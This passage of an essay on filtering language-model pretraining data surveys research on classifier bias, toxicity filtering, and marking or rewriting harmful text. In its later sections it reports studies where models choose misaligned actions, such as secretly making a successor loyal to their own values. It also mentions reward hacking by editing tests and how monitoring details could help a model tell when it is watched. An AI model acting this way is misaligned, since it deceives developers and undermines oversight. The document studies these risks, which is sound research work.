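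Language filters, which are meant to remove non-English pages, also gave mixed results. Dolma's filter correctly recognised every document in a collection of spoken and written English from nine countries. *AboutMe* (2024) found that on ordinary web pages, another filter, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, partly because language filters can mistake the names of products, people and places for foreign text. A curated collection may contain fewer of these names than the web does.

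The direction of gender bias depends on the filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* found that a toxicity classifier used for Dolma removed 0.9% of the mentions of Western women in a web sample and 0.3% of those of Western men. Because it removed so few sentences, women's share of all mentions fell only from 21.5% to 21.4%. A quality classifier trained on OpenWebText removed 33.1% of the mentions of Western women and 44.6% of those of Western men, which raised women's share to 24.7%. Harm filters such as the toxicity classifier can still greatly affect particular people even when the overall change is small. Among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor.

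### Training models on filtered text

Welbl and colleagues ran the main experiment that traces classifier bias through to the trained model. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 and on three filtered versions of it, which excluded documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. The models had the same architecture and number of training steps, so differences between them should come from the filtering.

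The thresholds were very low compared with the 0.7 to 0.9 that the researchers recommend for moderating comments. After C4 was filtered with the word list, only 0.6% of its documents scored 0.5 or more. The strictest filter removed 78% of the documents, fewer than 1% of which had scored that high, so it mostly removed text that Perspective had scored as probably harmless.

To measure toxicity, the researchers had each model continue each of 100,000 web sentence openings 25 times. They counted the openings with at least one continuation that scored above 0.5 on Perspective. They also measured loss on C4 documents that scored below 0.1 and on those that scored 0.5 or more.

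| Filter | Documents kept | Harmless openings with a toxic continuation | Toxic openings with a toxic continuation | Loss on low-scoring text | Loss on high-scoring text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Above 0.2 removed | 85% | 28% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Above 0.1 removed | 57% | 20% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Above 0.05 removed | 22% | 17% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

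Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic, so filtering achieved some of what people want from it. Even the strictest filter lowered their ratings for clarity, grammar and consistency with the opening by at most two percentage points.

The higher loss on high-scoring text is partly intended, because a developer who filters out abuse presumably doesn't mind if the model predicts abuse badly. Most of that increase came with the mildest filter, which hardly changed the loss on low-scoring text. Stricter filters reduced toxicity further but did increasing harm to the model's general performance. The model trained with the strictest filter had about the same overall loss as a smaller model, with 417 million parameters, trained on all of C4. On LAMBADA, a test of following context over a long passage, its accuracy was 34.9%, compared with 50.1% for the unfiltered model and 41.9% for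 the smaller one.

The researchers then measured how filtering affected text about different groups. Some text is harder to predict to begin with, so they compared each filtered model with the unfiltered one on the same sentences. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model did about equally well for women and men, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for women. Among sentences about four American ethnic groups, filtering raised the loss least for European Americans and most for Hispanic Americans, even though the unfiltered model had predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans best, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans. Wikipedia biographies contain little abuse, so these increases are unwanted side effects.

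The dialect comparison used 10,000 tweets each in African American and White-aligned English. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on African American English (5.53 versus 4.77), so it gave the typical token in those tweets less than half the probability it gave one in White-aligned English. Filtering widened this gap, though some of the widening might be legitimate if the tweets in African American English happened to include more real abuse.

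Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, reduced this problem by using tweets that Perspective rated as non-toxic, each with versions in both dialects. They found the same bias after detoxifying GPT-2, an older model, either by training it further on non-toxic comments or by using a toxicity score to steer or select its output. They didn't filter pretraining data. One steering method had adjustable strength. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text, derived from the loss) was about three times as high on the African American English versions as on the others. At the strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Paid raters also preferred the detoxified models' continuations less often when the opening was in African American English, and the models tended to change the subject.

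Welbl and colleagues' human ratings also offer some evidence against the idea that models write more toxic text when prompted in African American English. With tweets as prompts and no filtering, Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 72% of the tweets in African American English and 59% of those in White-aligned English. With the strictest filter, the figures were 22% and 14%. But human raters gave the unfiltered model's continuations average toxicity ratings of 0.11 and 0.10 for the two dialects, and the filtered model's 0.02 and 0.04. The apparent difference between dialects therefore seems to come largely from Perspective. By the human ratings, filtering helped speakers of African American English at least as much as speakers of White-aligned English.

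There were only 100 continuations for each model and dialect, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. The ratings also measure only toxicity, not whether the model understood the tweet. A model that ignored the tweet and wrote about the weather would get a perfect score. Understanding the dialect may matter more than being able to write in it. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English, but those users still need a chatbot to understand them.

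### Why most high scores became false alarms

Welbl and colleagues had people check continuations with Perspective scores above 0.75. The more strongly the team had detoxified a model, the less often people agreed that these continuations were toxic. After the strongest interventions, most were false positives.

The share of a classifier's flags that are correct can fall even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are toxic, and a classifier flags 80% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. About 81% of the flagged outputs are then toxic. If filtering cuts the toxic outputs to 0.5%, only about 29% of the flagged outputs are toxic, because there are far fewer toxic outputs and about as many harmless ones.

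Some false alarms probably survive filtering, even though Perspective had also scored the training documents, because a phrase that triggers the classifier in a short output can appear in a longer document with a low score. A model with both filtered training data and filtered output still produced a description of a Belgian-style ale that scored 0.90 and an advertisement for double bass lessons that scored 0.95.

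Other false alarms reflected the classifier's known biases. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the unfiltered model's continuations, in 4.1% of those scoring above 0.5, and in 30.2% of the high-scoring continuations from the model with the strictest filter. The figure for "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. In a rough check of 50 continuations, one of the researchers judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. A developer who lowered the score further would partly be teaching the model to avoid mentioning gay people.

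### Why a small loss gap does not prove low bias

Large differences in loss between groups are good evidence of bias, but a model can still be biased when the differences are small. Loss per token mostly measures how well a model continues a text, and it hardly changes if the model is unlikely to start such a text.

Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter on a model's output. Suppose the filter accepts each text $x$ with probability $c(x)$, which is never below some small number $\varepsilon$, and makes the model try again after a rejection. If $p(x)$ is the model's original probability for the text, the weighting rule for training objectives also gives its new probability:

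$$p_{\text{new}}(x)=\frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z}\ge \varepsilon\,p(x)$$

Here $Z$ is the average acceptance rate, which can't exceed one. For a text of $n$ tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most

$$\frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

If a filter rejected all but one in a hundred million of the texts that mention an actress, the model would almost never write about one. Yet its loss on a 500-token article about an actress would rise by at most 0.037 per token. By comparison, the strictest training filter raised the loss on even the least toxic documents by 0.17.

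The argument also applies to filtered training data, at least for a perfect learner, because the same rule describes what that learner would learn. In the earlier example, where a dialect's share fell from 1% to 0.46%, suppose the model still continued text in the dialect as well as before but started it less than half as often. Its loss on a 500-token document in the dialect would rise by less than 0.002 per token. A developer who wants to know whether a model still writes about a group therefore has to sample from the model and count how often it does.

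### Newer models and other kinds of text

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave recent models matched reasoning problems in Standard American English and African American English. The Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and GPT-5.5 families all did worse on African American English, including their larger models. The problem seems to lie mostly in what the models learned, rather than in tokenizers splitting the dialect's spellings into more pieces. When Yang made nine of the smaller models read one character at a time, the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four.

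That is consistent with biased filtering, but doesn't show that filtering was the cause. The dialect is already rare on the web, and post-training could also contribute, since some reward models in the study penalised the dialect in full reasoning problems. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train recent models with and without the filter, as Welbl and colleagues did in 2021, and give both versions Yang's test.

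Much of the bias would disappear if developers could do without strict filters. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argues that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all, because large models that train for long enough benefit even from text that looks poor. Keeping a dialect that a classifier scores badly would then sacrifice less performance. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for German, where training repeatedly on a small, strictly filtered set beat a single pass through a larger, more loosely filtered one. The two may disagree because their compute budgets and models differ. Both conclusions are about overall performance, which could improve while performance on one dialect gets worse.

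For political text, the available comparison suggests a small effect. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify documents from the two stages of Olmo 3's pretraining. The broad first stage had 1.77 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, and the more heavily filtered second stage had 1.66. Both kinds were rarer in the second stage. This wasn't a controlled test of filtering. The classifier also missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher.

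A larger shift could matter, because the researchers also found a correlation of 0.88 between the positions in the training data and those the models expressed on eight policy issues. This doesn't prove that the documents caused the models' positions. But if a filter removed one side's arguments much more often than the other's, its developer would have reason to check the model's political positions as well as its benchmark scores.

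## Why approving of a document differs from wanting a model trained on it

Since much of the harm that filters do comes from classifiers' mistakes, a developer might hope that a better classifier would fix it. But the case for filtering needs more than an accurate classifier. In its simplest form, it has three premises:

1. A document's score tracks whether people would want a model to write that document.
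2. A model writes the kind of text it learned from.
3. Nothing else about the document affects whether people get the model they want.

If all three premises are true, dropping the low-scoring documents gives people more of what they want. Existing classifiers fall well short of the first premise, but suppose a classifier agreed with careful, well-informed readers about every page on the web.

Suppose a retired teacher loses her savings to a caller who claims to be from her bank's fraud team. To warn others, she posts everything she remembers on a consumer forum, including the caller's opening line, how he got her to read out a security code, and what he said when she hesitated. Her post is close to a working script. Readers may be glad she wrote it and still not want a chatbot to produce such a script on request. The perfect classifier therefore gives the post a low score, and the filter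 drops it.

But people also want a model that can help the next victim. If a man describes a similar call and asks whether it was genuine, the model has to recognise the trick, and it would learn to do so from posts like the teacher's. Losing one post hardly matters, but the filter removes every post like it. The classifier's score correctly reflected what people want a model to write. The third premise fails because people want a model to understand a lot of text that they don't want it to write.

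Having the classifier score the post by its usefulness for training would repair the argument, but raters would then have to predict a document's effect on a model. The labelling experiment in *DataComp-LM* suggests that people are bad at this. The effect also depends on the rest of the corpus. A model may learn a lot from the first hundred accounts of a scam and almost nothing from the ten-thousandth, so no score based on one document alone can be entirely right.

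### Recognising toxic text

The same conflict between writing and understanding arises with abuse. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured both in models with 1.5 billion parameters. They removed C4 documents with Perspective scores above a threshold and trained a new model on each filtered version. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

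The team measured toxic writing by counting how often Perspective gave a high score to a model's continuations of various prompts. They measured recognition by fine-tuning every model on the same labelled examples of offensive text and testing it on new ones. They also tested question answering. The table shows changes relative to the unfiltered model.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic writing | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
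|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

(These thresholds aren't comparable with those of Welbl and colleagues, whose copy of C4 had already been through a word list.)

The strictest filter halved toxic writing, which is a large benefit, but it also made recognition worse, mostly on the hardest cases. The score dropped from 84.2 to 75.6 on the last round of DynaHate, a set of examples designed to fool classifiers, and only from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen, an easier test. A model that spots obvious abuse but misses disguised abuse is much less useful to a moderator than the small average drop suggests.

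Having less text to train on is a reasonable explanation for the models' worse question answering, as the team acknowledges. It doesn't explain the recognition results well, because a quality filter that kept only 46% of C4 improved recognition by 1.8%. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since the paper gives two sets of scores for a model trained on unfiltered C4, and they differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test.

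The 52% reduction is as circular as Korbak and colleagues' toxicity results because Perspective both selected the training text and scored the models' writing. The recognition tests used other labels, so their result is less vulnerable to this problem.

Quality filtering increased toxic writing by 7 to 11%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that books may explain this, because their quality classifier rated books highly even though books contained more profanity and sexual content than most other sources. A reader can approve of a novel's dialogue without wanting a chatbot to produce dialogue like it.

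The team recommends that developers use pretraining to teach a model to recognise toxicity and use later methods to stop the model from writing it, which is good advice only if those later methods work.

### Toxic text and later detoxification

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic training text could make those later methods work better. They trained models with about a billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0 to 25%. Every model got the same amount of C4. They trained each version twice.

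Their reasoning starts from how a network stores concepts. It has to represent many more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. If $v_i$ is a vector of length one pointing in the direction for concept $i$, the entanglement of that concept is its largest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\ne i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

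Entanglement measures how much another concept moves when a developer pushes the network's activity away from concept $i$, from zero (no other concept moves) to one (another concept moves just as far). In a tiny network with four dimensions and twelve concepts to represent, rare concepts were more entangled, and adding examples of them reduced their entanglement. A model that has seen little abuse may similarly store toxicity in nearly the same direction as a harmless concept, so suppressing toxicity would damage that concept too.

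Results from the larger models partly supported this idea. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity were slightly better at detecting toxic text when the models' training data had included 4chan. The researchers then compared ways of making the models less toxic. Steering pushes the activity away from toxicity while the model generates text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives Perspective toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts.

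| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen: clean data | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean data | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

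Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, as expected. After every treatment, it was less toxic than the clean model. The difference was large with DPO and small with supervised fine-tuning. With steering, it was greatest at around 10% 4chan data, and toxicity rose again above that level.

Strong steering brought the 4chan model's ToxiGen score down to 2.6 but also raised the model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23. It is fairer to compare models with similar losses, such as the 4chan model under medium steering (2.85) and the clean model under strong steering (2.88). Of these two, the 4chan model scored much better on ToxiGen (8.2 compared with 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 compared with 13.3). So the benefit is real in these models, but less general than the paper's title suggests.

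Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts optimised to draw out harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. With so few prompts, that gap could easily be due to chance.

These models are very small by current standards, and the team says developers should find the best proportion by experiment. A corpus that is one-tenth 4chan also probably contains far more concentrated abuse than an unfiltered web crawl, so a developer who only switched off a toxicity filter might see a much smaller effect.

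### Stories about misbehaving AI

The second premise, that a model writes the kind of text it learned from, is roughly right for tone and vocabulary. But a model can also learn from what a text describes. People would object if a chatbot deceived its makers to avoid a shutdown, but few would object if it wrote a good short story about an AI that did. A base model told that it is an AI assistant has to predict what an AI assistant would do next, and stories and essays about AI are evidence for that prediction. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* raises this possibility for current AI agents, under the name self-fulfilling misalignment.

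In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested it by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they removed AI-related text using a list of keywords. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AIs in high-stakes situations chose either well or badly. These documents included research papers, news articles, lectures and science fiction.

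The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it faithful to the official specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The team wrote the synthetic documents around 2,671 of these scenarios and held back the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

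| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is the most striking result, and it carried over to questions that the documents hadn't covered. The rise to 51% is much weaker evidence, because a model picking at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, and the added documents made no difference on the held-back questions. The effect of ordinary web text about AI is better supported, because removing it lowered misalignment on both sets of questions. But the keyword list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including neutral discussion of AI, so the experiment can't show that the frightening stories were responsible.

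Ordinary scorers would presumably miss all of this, because an essay about how an AI might deceive its developers is neither rude nor badly written. The pretraining corpus was DCLM, so the text that the keyword list flagged had already passed a strict quality classifier. To catch such text, a scorer would have to judge what it implies about how an AI assistant behaves, rather than whether it is good.

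The main objection to removing stories of AI misconduct from the training data is that a model needs them to recognise misconduct, including its own. Suppose that during later training a model finds it can pass a programming test by editing the test. Having read about this kind of cheating would give it some basis for recognising that developers don't want it. Otherwise, it would have little to go on except that the trick earned a reward. A model trained without such text would also give poor advice to anyone studying the risks of AI.

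Tice and colleagues partly share this view. They think their filtered model probably hadn't learned the relevant considerations, and many of their successful documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option before rejecting it. Their results after post-training also fit the objection. The model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI was less misaligned than the unfiltered one, which resembles what Li and colleagues found with 4chan. The model trained on stories of good behaviour still did best. When both were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

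The team trained one model per condition and tested it on choices between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world. Adding the documents also lowered scores on standard benchmarks by an average of two to four percentage points.

More recent work suggests that such effects can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) further trained base models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented world where an AI assigns ships to trade routes. The AI follows a charter of rules in one version and maximises profit in the other. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

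When the motives later conflicted, the largest model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit, it did so only 13% of the time. The two versions endorsed the charter about equally in conversation. The 190 million tokens of documents had therefore taught the model what the charter was, but a few demonstrations largely determined whether it followed the charter.

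This doesn't contradict Tice and colleagues' result. Their post-training data dealt mainly with misuse and toxicity and had few examples of an AI choosing whether to deceive anyone, so little in it competed with the stories. Together, the two studies suggest that a document's effect on behaviour depends heavily on what the developer does later, which nobody scoring the document can know.

### Marking and rewriting instead of removing

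Developers can keep a text's information without treating the text as something to imitate. With conditional training, for example, the teacher's post about the bank scam would stay in the corpus with a *bad* token in front of it.

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues rewrote much of the harmful text in their corpus. They had a language model rate how harmful web pages were, from 0 (harmless) to 5, and trained a small classifier on the ratings. They then scored the corpus with both this classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model, and used the higher score to decide how to treat each page. Taking the higher score misses less harmful text but flags more harmless text.

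- They kept pages with a score of 0 unchanged.
- For scores of 1 to 3, another language model rewrote the page in one of twelve styles, such as a podcast or a classroom lecture, and explained why the subject was sensitive.
- They turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into conversations in which one person asks for something harmful and the other refuses and gives a reason. They also rewrote these conversations as educational articles about the moral issue.
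- In a further version, they inserted a special harm tag at random places in unsafe text, at about 5% of the positions.

The model learns to predict the harm tag wherever the text is harmful, so the probability it assigns to the tag can be used to detect harmful text. The team uses this probability in a procedure called SafeBeam. At each step, SafeBeam considers several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to a harm tag, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

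The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on these different kinds of text, then gave them all ordinary safety training, after which they all refused most harmful requests. The differences appeared after further training on school mathematics problems, which had nothing to do with safety but undid much of what the models had learned about refusing.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
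|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with harm tags and SafeBeam | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model worse than no filtering. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, though the difference is only five points. The larger improvements could also have occurred because the refusals and moral lessons are new text that demonstrates the behaviour the test measures. Together, these additions account for more than half of the fall from 43.8% to 20.0%. Like Tice and colleagues' results, this is at least as much evidence for adding good examples as for keeping bad ones.

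The tags had to be part of pretraining to work well. When the team added them only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. Average scores on standard benchmarks barely changed under any of the data treatments.

Rewriting a document can also make it less informative. One of the team's examples starts from an archive page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The page records the date and place, and says that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewritten version opens with a conversation between a mother and child about a picture of "some people hanging from trees". The published opening leaves out Duluth, the date and the souvenir trade, and adds trees that the original doesn't mention. It attributes the killings to racism and "a lack of understanding and respect", which is gentler and vaguer than the facts it replaces. A model trained on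 the original would be more useful to a history student.

Scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, show a similar pattern, although the differences are small enough to be noise. The model trained on raw text scored 35.2%, the one trained only on safe pages 34.6%, and the one with rewritten pages 33.0%. So there is no sign here that rewriting recovered facts lost in filtering.

Scoring errors also matter more when a high score leads to a rewrite. One language model the team tried gave a score of 4 to a cheerful article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. The team chose a different model for its final scores, but with the first model the pipeline would have turned the article into a refusal.

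*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared starting points using the same data and model size. Models trained only on safe pages until rewritten, refusal and tagged text was added after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. With ordinary generation, the least safe base model was the one that never saw this text, and the safest were those that started it after 20% or 60%. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% worked best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the harm tag meant.

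Starting earlier also added more text, so timing wasn't the only difference, though safety didn't rise steadily with the amount added. The study shares several researchers with *Safety Pretraining* and reuses its data, so it isn't fully independent support for the finding about filtered text.

Marking also leaves the developer dependent on a score. A SafeBeam model avoids whatever the safety scorer would have labeled harmful, even when that label would have been wrong. In Sam and colleagues' tests, the models that had seen harm tags earliest refused slightly more harmless requests under SafeBeam, although the answers they gave were more often helpful. Anyone with a copy of the model can also bypass the protection by generating text without SafeBeam.

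### Which text to remove

The best evidence for filtering comes from base models, before any further training. Removing toxic pages halved toxic writing in Longpre and colleagues' models, and removing AI-related text made Tice and colleagues' models choose fewer misaligned actions. The evidence for keeping and marking documents is mostly about how well models recognise unwanted text and how they behave after later training. A developer who releases a raw base model therefore has more reason to filter than one who releases a finished assistant.

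The kind of content matters at least as much. A useful test is whether a model that understood the text would do more good than harm. Some technical knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, is dangerous for a model to understand, and tagging the text as harmful would leave that knowledge in the model. Private phone numbers are a simpler case, because hardly anyone benefits when a model knows them. There is a strong argument for removing both from the training data.

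People often need a model to understand abuse, propaganda and scams. Scam victims, unlike fraudsters, don't already know the script. The better default is probably to keep such text, mark it, and add examples of a good response. The risk is that later training fails to stop the model from writing scams itself. That risk is greater for models with public weights, which anyone can train further, since even training on school mathematics weakened the safety training in Maini and colleagues' models.

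Different kinds of text about AI misconduct need different treatment. General discussion of deception gives a model the context to recognise it, and the results so far suggest that adding accounts of good behaviour works better than removing accounts of bad behaviour. But a detailed description of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when someone is watching. Tice and colleagues suggest that filtering may still be right for such text, even though a careful reader would probably give it a high score.

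## What happens as selection becomes stricter

In several experiments, filtering pretraining text more strictly has made models worse past some point, even though a stricter threshold should leave better text if the score tracks quality at all. The usual explanation is Goodhart's law. Some developers have filtered very strictly. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, for example, discarded about 98.7% of its web text.

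### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect by what breaks the relationship between proxy and goal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, and it affects every imperfect score. Such a score is part quality and part error, so choosing the highest-scoring pages also means choosing pages whose errors raised their scores. For example, a mediocre page about volcanoes may happen to use many of the words that a quality classifier rewards. A strict filter lets through many pages like this one, so the surviving text is worse on average than its scores suggest.

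Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are related differently at extreme values than in the ordinary range. On most web pages, more school vocabulary may well mean more teaching, but the pages with the most school vocabulary could be keyword lists written for search engines. The top quality label for code in Cui and colleagues' experiment may be another case. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates extremal Goodhart to the difficulty of extrapolating, and warns that the change in the relationship can be sharp and hard to anticipate. A developer who checks a classifier on a random sample of pages will see hardly any extreme pages.

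Causal Goodhart requires someone to change the proxy, or something that affects it, instead of only selecting. An encyclopaedic tone probably goes with useful content because careful writers tend to produce both, but adding the tone to a finished page, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did, can raise its score without adding any information. (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has a similar example, in which longer answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long.)

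Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with a different goal. For example, a company that wants chatbots to recommend its vitamin pills could score several drafts of an advert with a public quality classifier and publish the highest-scoring one.

Moving a threshold only changes which existing pages are kept, so by itself it can cause only regressional and extremal Goodhart effects. If the pool already contains gamed pages, a strict filter can make them a much larger share of what is left.

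### Leo Gao's experiment

For *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Leo Gao trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on Common Crawl text filtered at six levels of strictness. The filter followed GPT-3's method, using a classifier trained to tell OpenWebText2 (another open copy of WebText) from ordinary web pages. The mildest setting discarded 41% of documents and the strictest 93%. Gao processed more raw text for the stricter settings so that every model had a 40 GB training set.

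Gao tested the models on 13 tasks. Several tasks showed no clear trend. On most of the others, performance first rose and then fell as the filter became stricter, and the strictest filter was best on almost none of them. The turning point differed from task to task. The experiment included no model trained on unfiltered text, so it doesn't show how much the mildest filter helped.

Gao suspected that the filter favoured text like OpenWebText2 over other good text. If it favoured good text of every kind, the share of book-like text should rise as junk is removed, because junk doesn't resemble books. Gao trained a second classifier to tell books from OpenWebText and ran it on each training set. The book-like share stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then fell sharply. In a similar test, the share of text like medical abstracts began to fall even earlier.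 Both declines began before the models got worse at the related tasks, LAMBADA (based on passages from novels) and PubMedQA (based on medical abstracts).

This check is fairly rough. The second classifier was trained only on books and OpenWebText, so it may have classified some junk as book-like because it was unlike OpenWebText. Part of the decline could therefore come from the filter removing junk, as intended. The drops on LAMBADA and PubMedQA are harder to explain by the removal of junk.

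### Whether noise can explain the decline

Gao attributed the worse results to regressional Goodhart. A simple calculation suggests that noise alone can't be the reason. Let a document's true quality be $G$ and its score be $S=G+X$, where the error $X$ is independent of $G$, and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one). Half of the variation in scores is then error, which makes this a rather poor classifier. The expected quality of a document with score $s$ is

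$$E[G\mid S=s]=\frac{s}{2}$$

Averaging over the documents that a filter keeps gives the following.

| Share kept | Mean score | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 |

The gap between score and quality grows as the filter gets stricter, so a developer who takes the scores at face value will overestimate the text's quality by more and more. The expected quality still improves, however. If the error had variance $\sigma^2$, text with score $s$ would have expected quality $s/(1+\sigma^2)$, which rises with $s$. More noise slows this rise, which makes strict filtering less effective but not harmful.

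But the result depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when errors follow a bell curve. If errors instead follow a power law, which makes huge errors much more common, and their tail is heavier than that of quality, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores.

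For example, suppose that one page in a thousand is machine-generated spam with a quality of −1, and that the classifier scores all the spam above nearly every other page. The other pages are the same as before. Keeping the top 10% still gives a mean quality of 1.22, and keeping the top 1% gives 1.62. But if the developer keeps only the top 0.2%, half of those pages are spam and the mean quality falls to 0.69.

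Errors like this do serious damage only when the share of documents the filter keeps is nearly as small as the share it badly misjudges. Gao's strictest filter kept about 7% of documents, so badly misjudged pages would have had to make up several percent of the web to cause a decline this way. That is possible, but lost variety seems a more likely explanation, and it fits the disappearance of book-like and medical text.

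### Why a corpus is not worth the sum of its documents

Later documents on a subject usually add less than earlier ones, as with the accounts of a scam. The calculation above leaves this out because it measures a corpus by the average quality of its documents, as if each document's value didn't depend on what else the model had been trained on.

Suppose $n$ pages of school science are worth $3\sqrt{n}$ to a model, and $n$ pages of fiction are worth $2\sqrt{n}$. The first page of science is worth more than the first page of fiction, so a perfectly accurate classifier that scores pages one at a time would rank every science page above every fiction page. A developer who keeps the 100 highest-scoring pages gets only science, worth 30. A mixture of 69 science pages and 31 fiction pages has a lower average score but is worth about 36. A better classifier of the same kind wouldn't help, because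 the filter made no scoring errors.

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, measured such interactions directly. They trained a partly trained model on pairs of documents and recorded how much its loss on a reference task fell. They then fitted a formula that predicts the value of a pair from the value $I$ of each document and the similarity of the two. With its starting settings, the formula is

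$$I(x_1,x_2)=I(x_1)+\bigl(1-\text{sim}(x_1,x_2)\bigr)\,I(x_2)$$

If two documents are identical, their similarity is 1 and the second adds nothing. If they are unrelated, the second adds its full value. If their similarity is negative, the second is worth more than it would be alone. When the researchers chose documents by individual value and by value as a group, the two selections diverged after only about a hundred documents, fewer than one training step usually contains.

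Choosing documents as a group improved the average score on 22 tasks by 10% over random selection for a model with 412 million parameters, but by only 4% for one with 1.4 billion. The random sample came from DCLM, which is already strictly filtered, so there may have been little left to gain. At 1.4 billion parameters, filtering DCLM a second time with FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised world knowledge scores from 30.8 to 33.6 but lowered reading comprehension scores from 22.1 to 14.7. The overall average hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed both effects.

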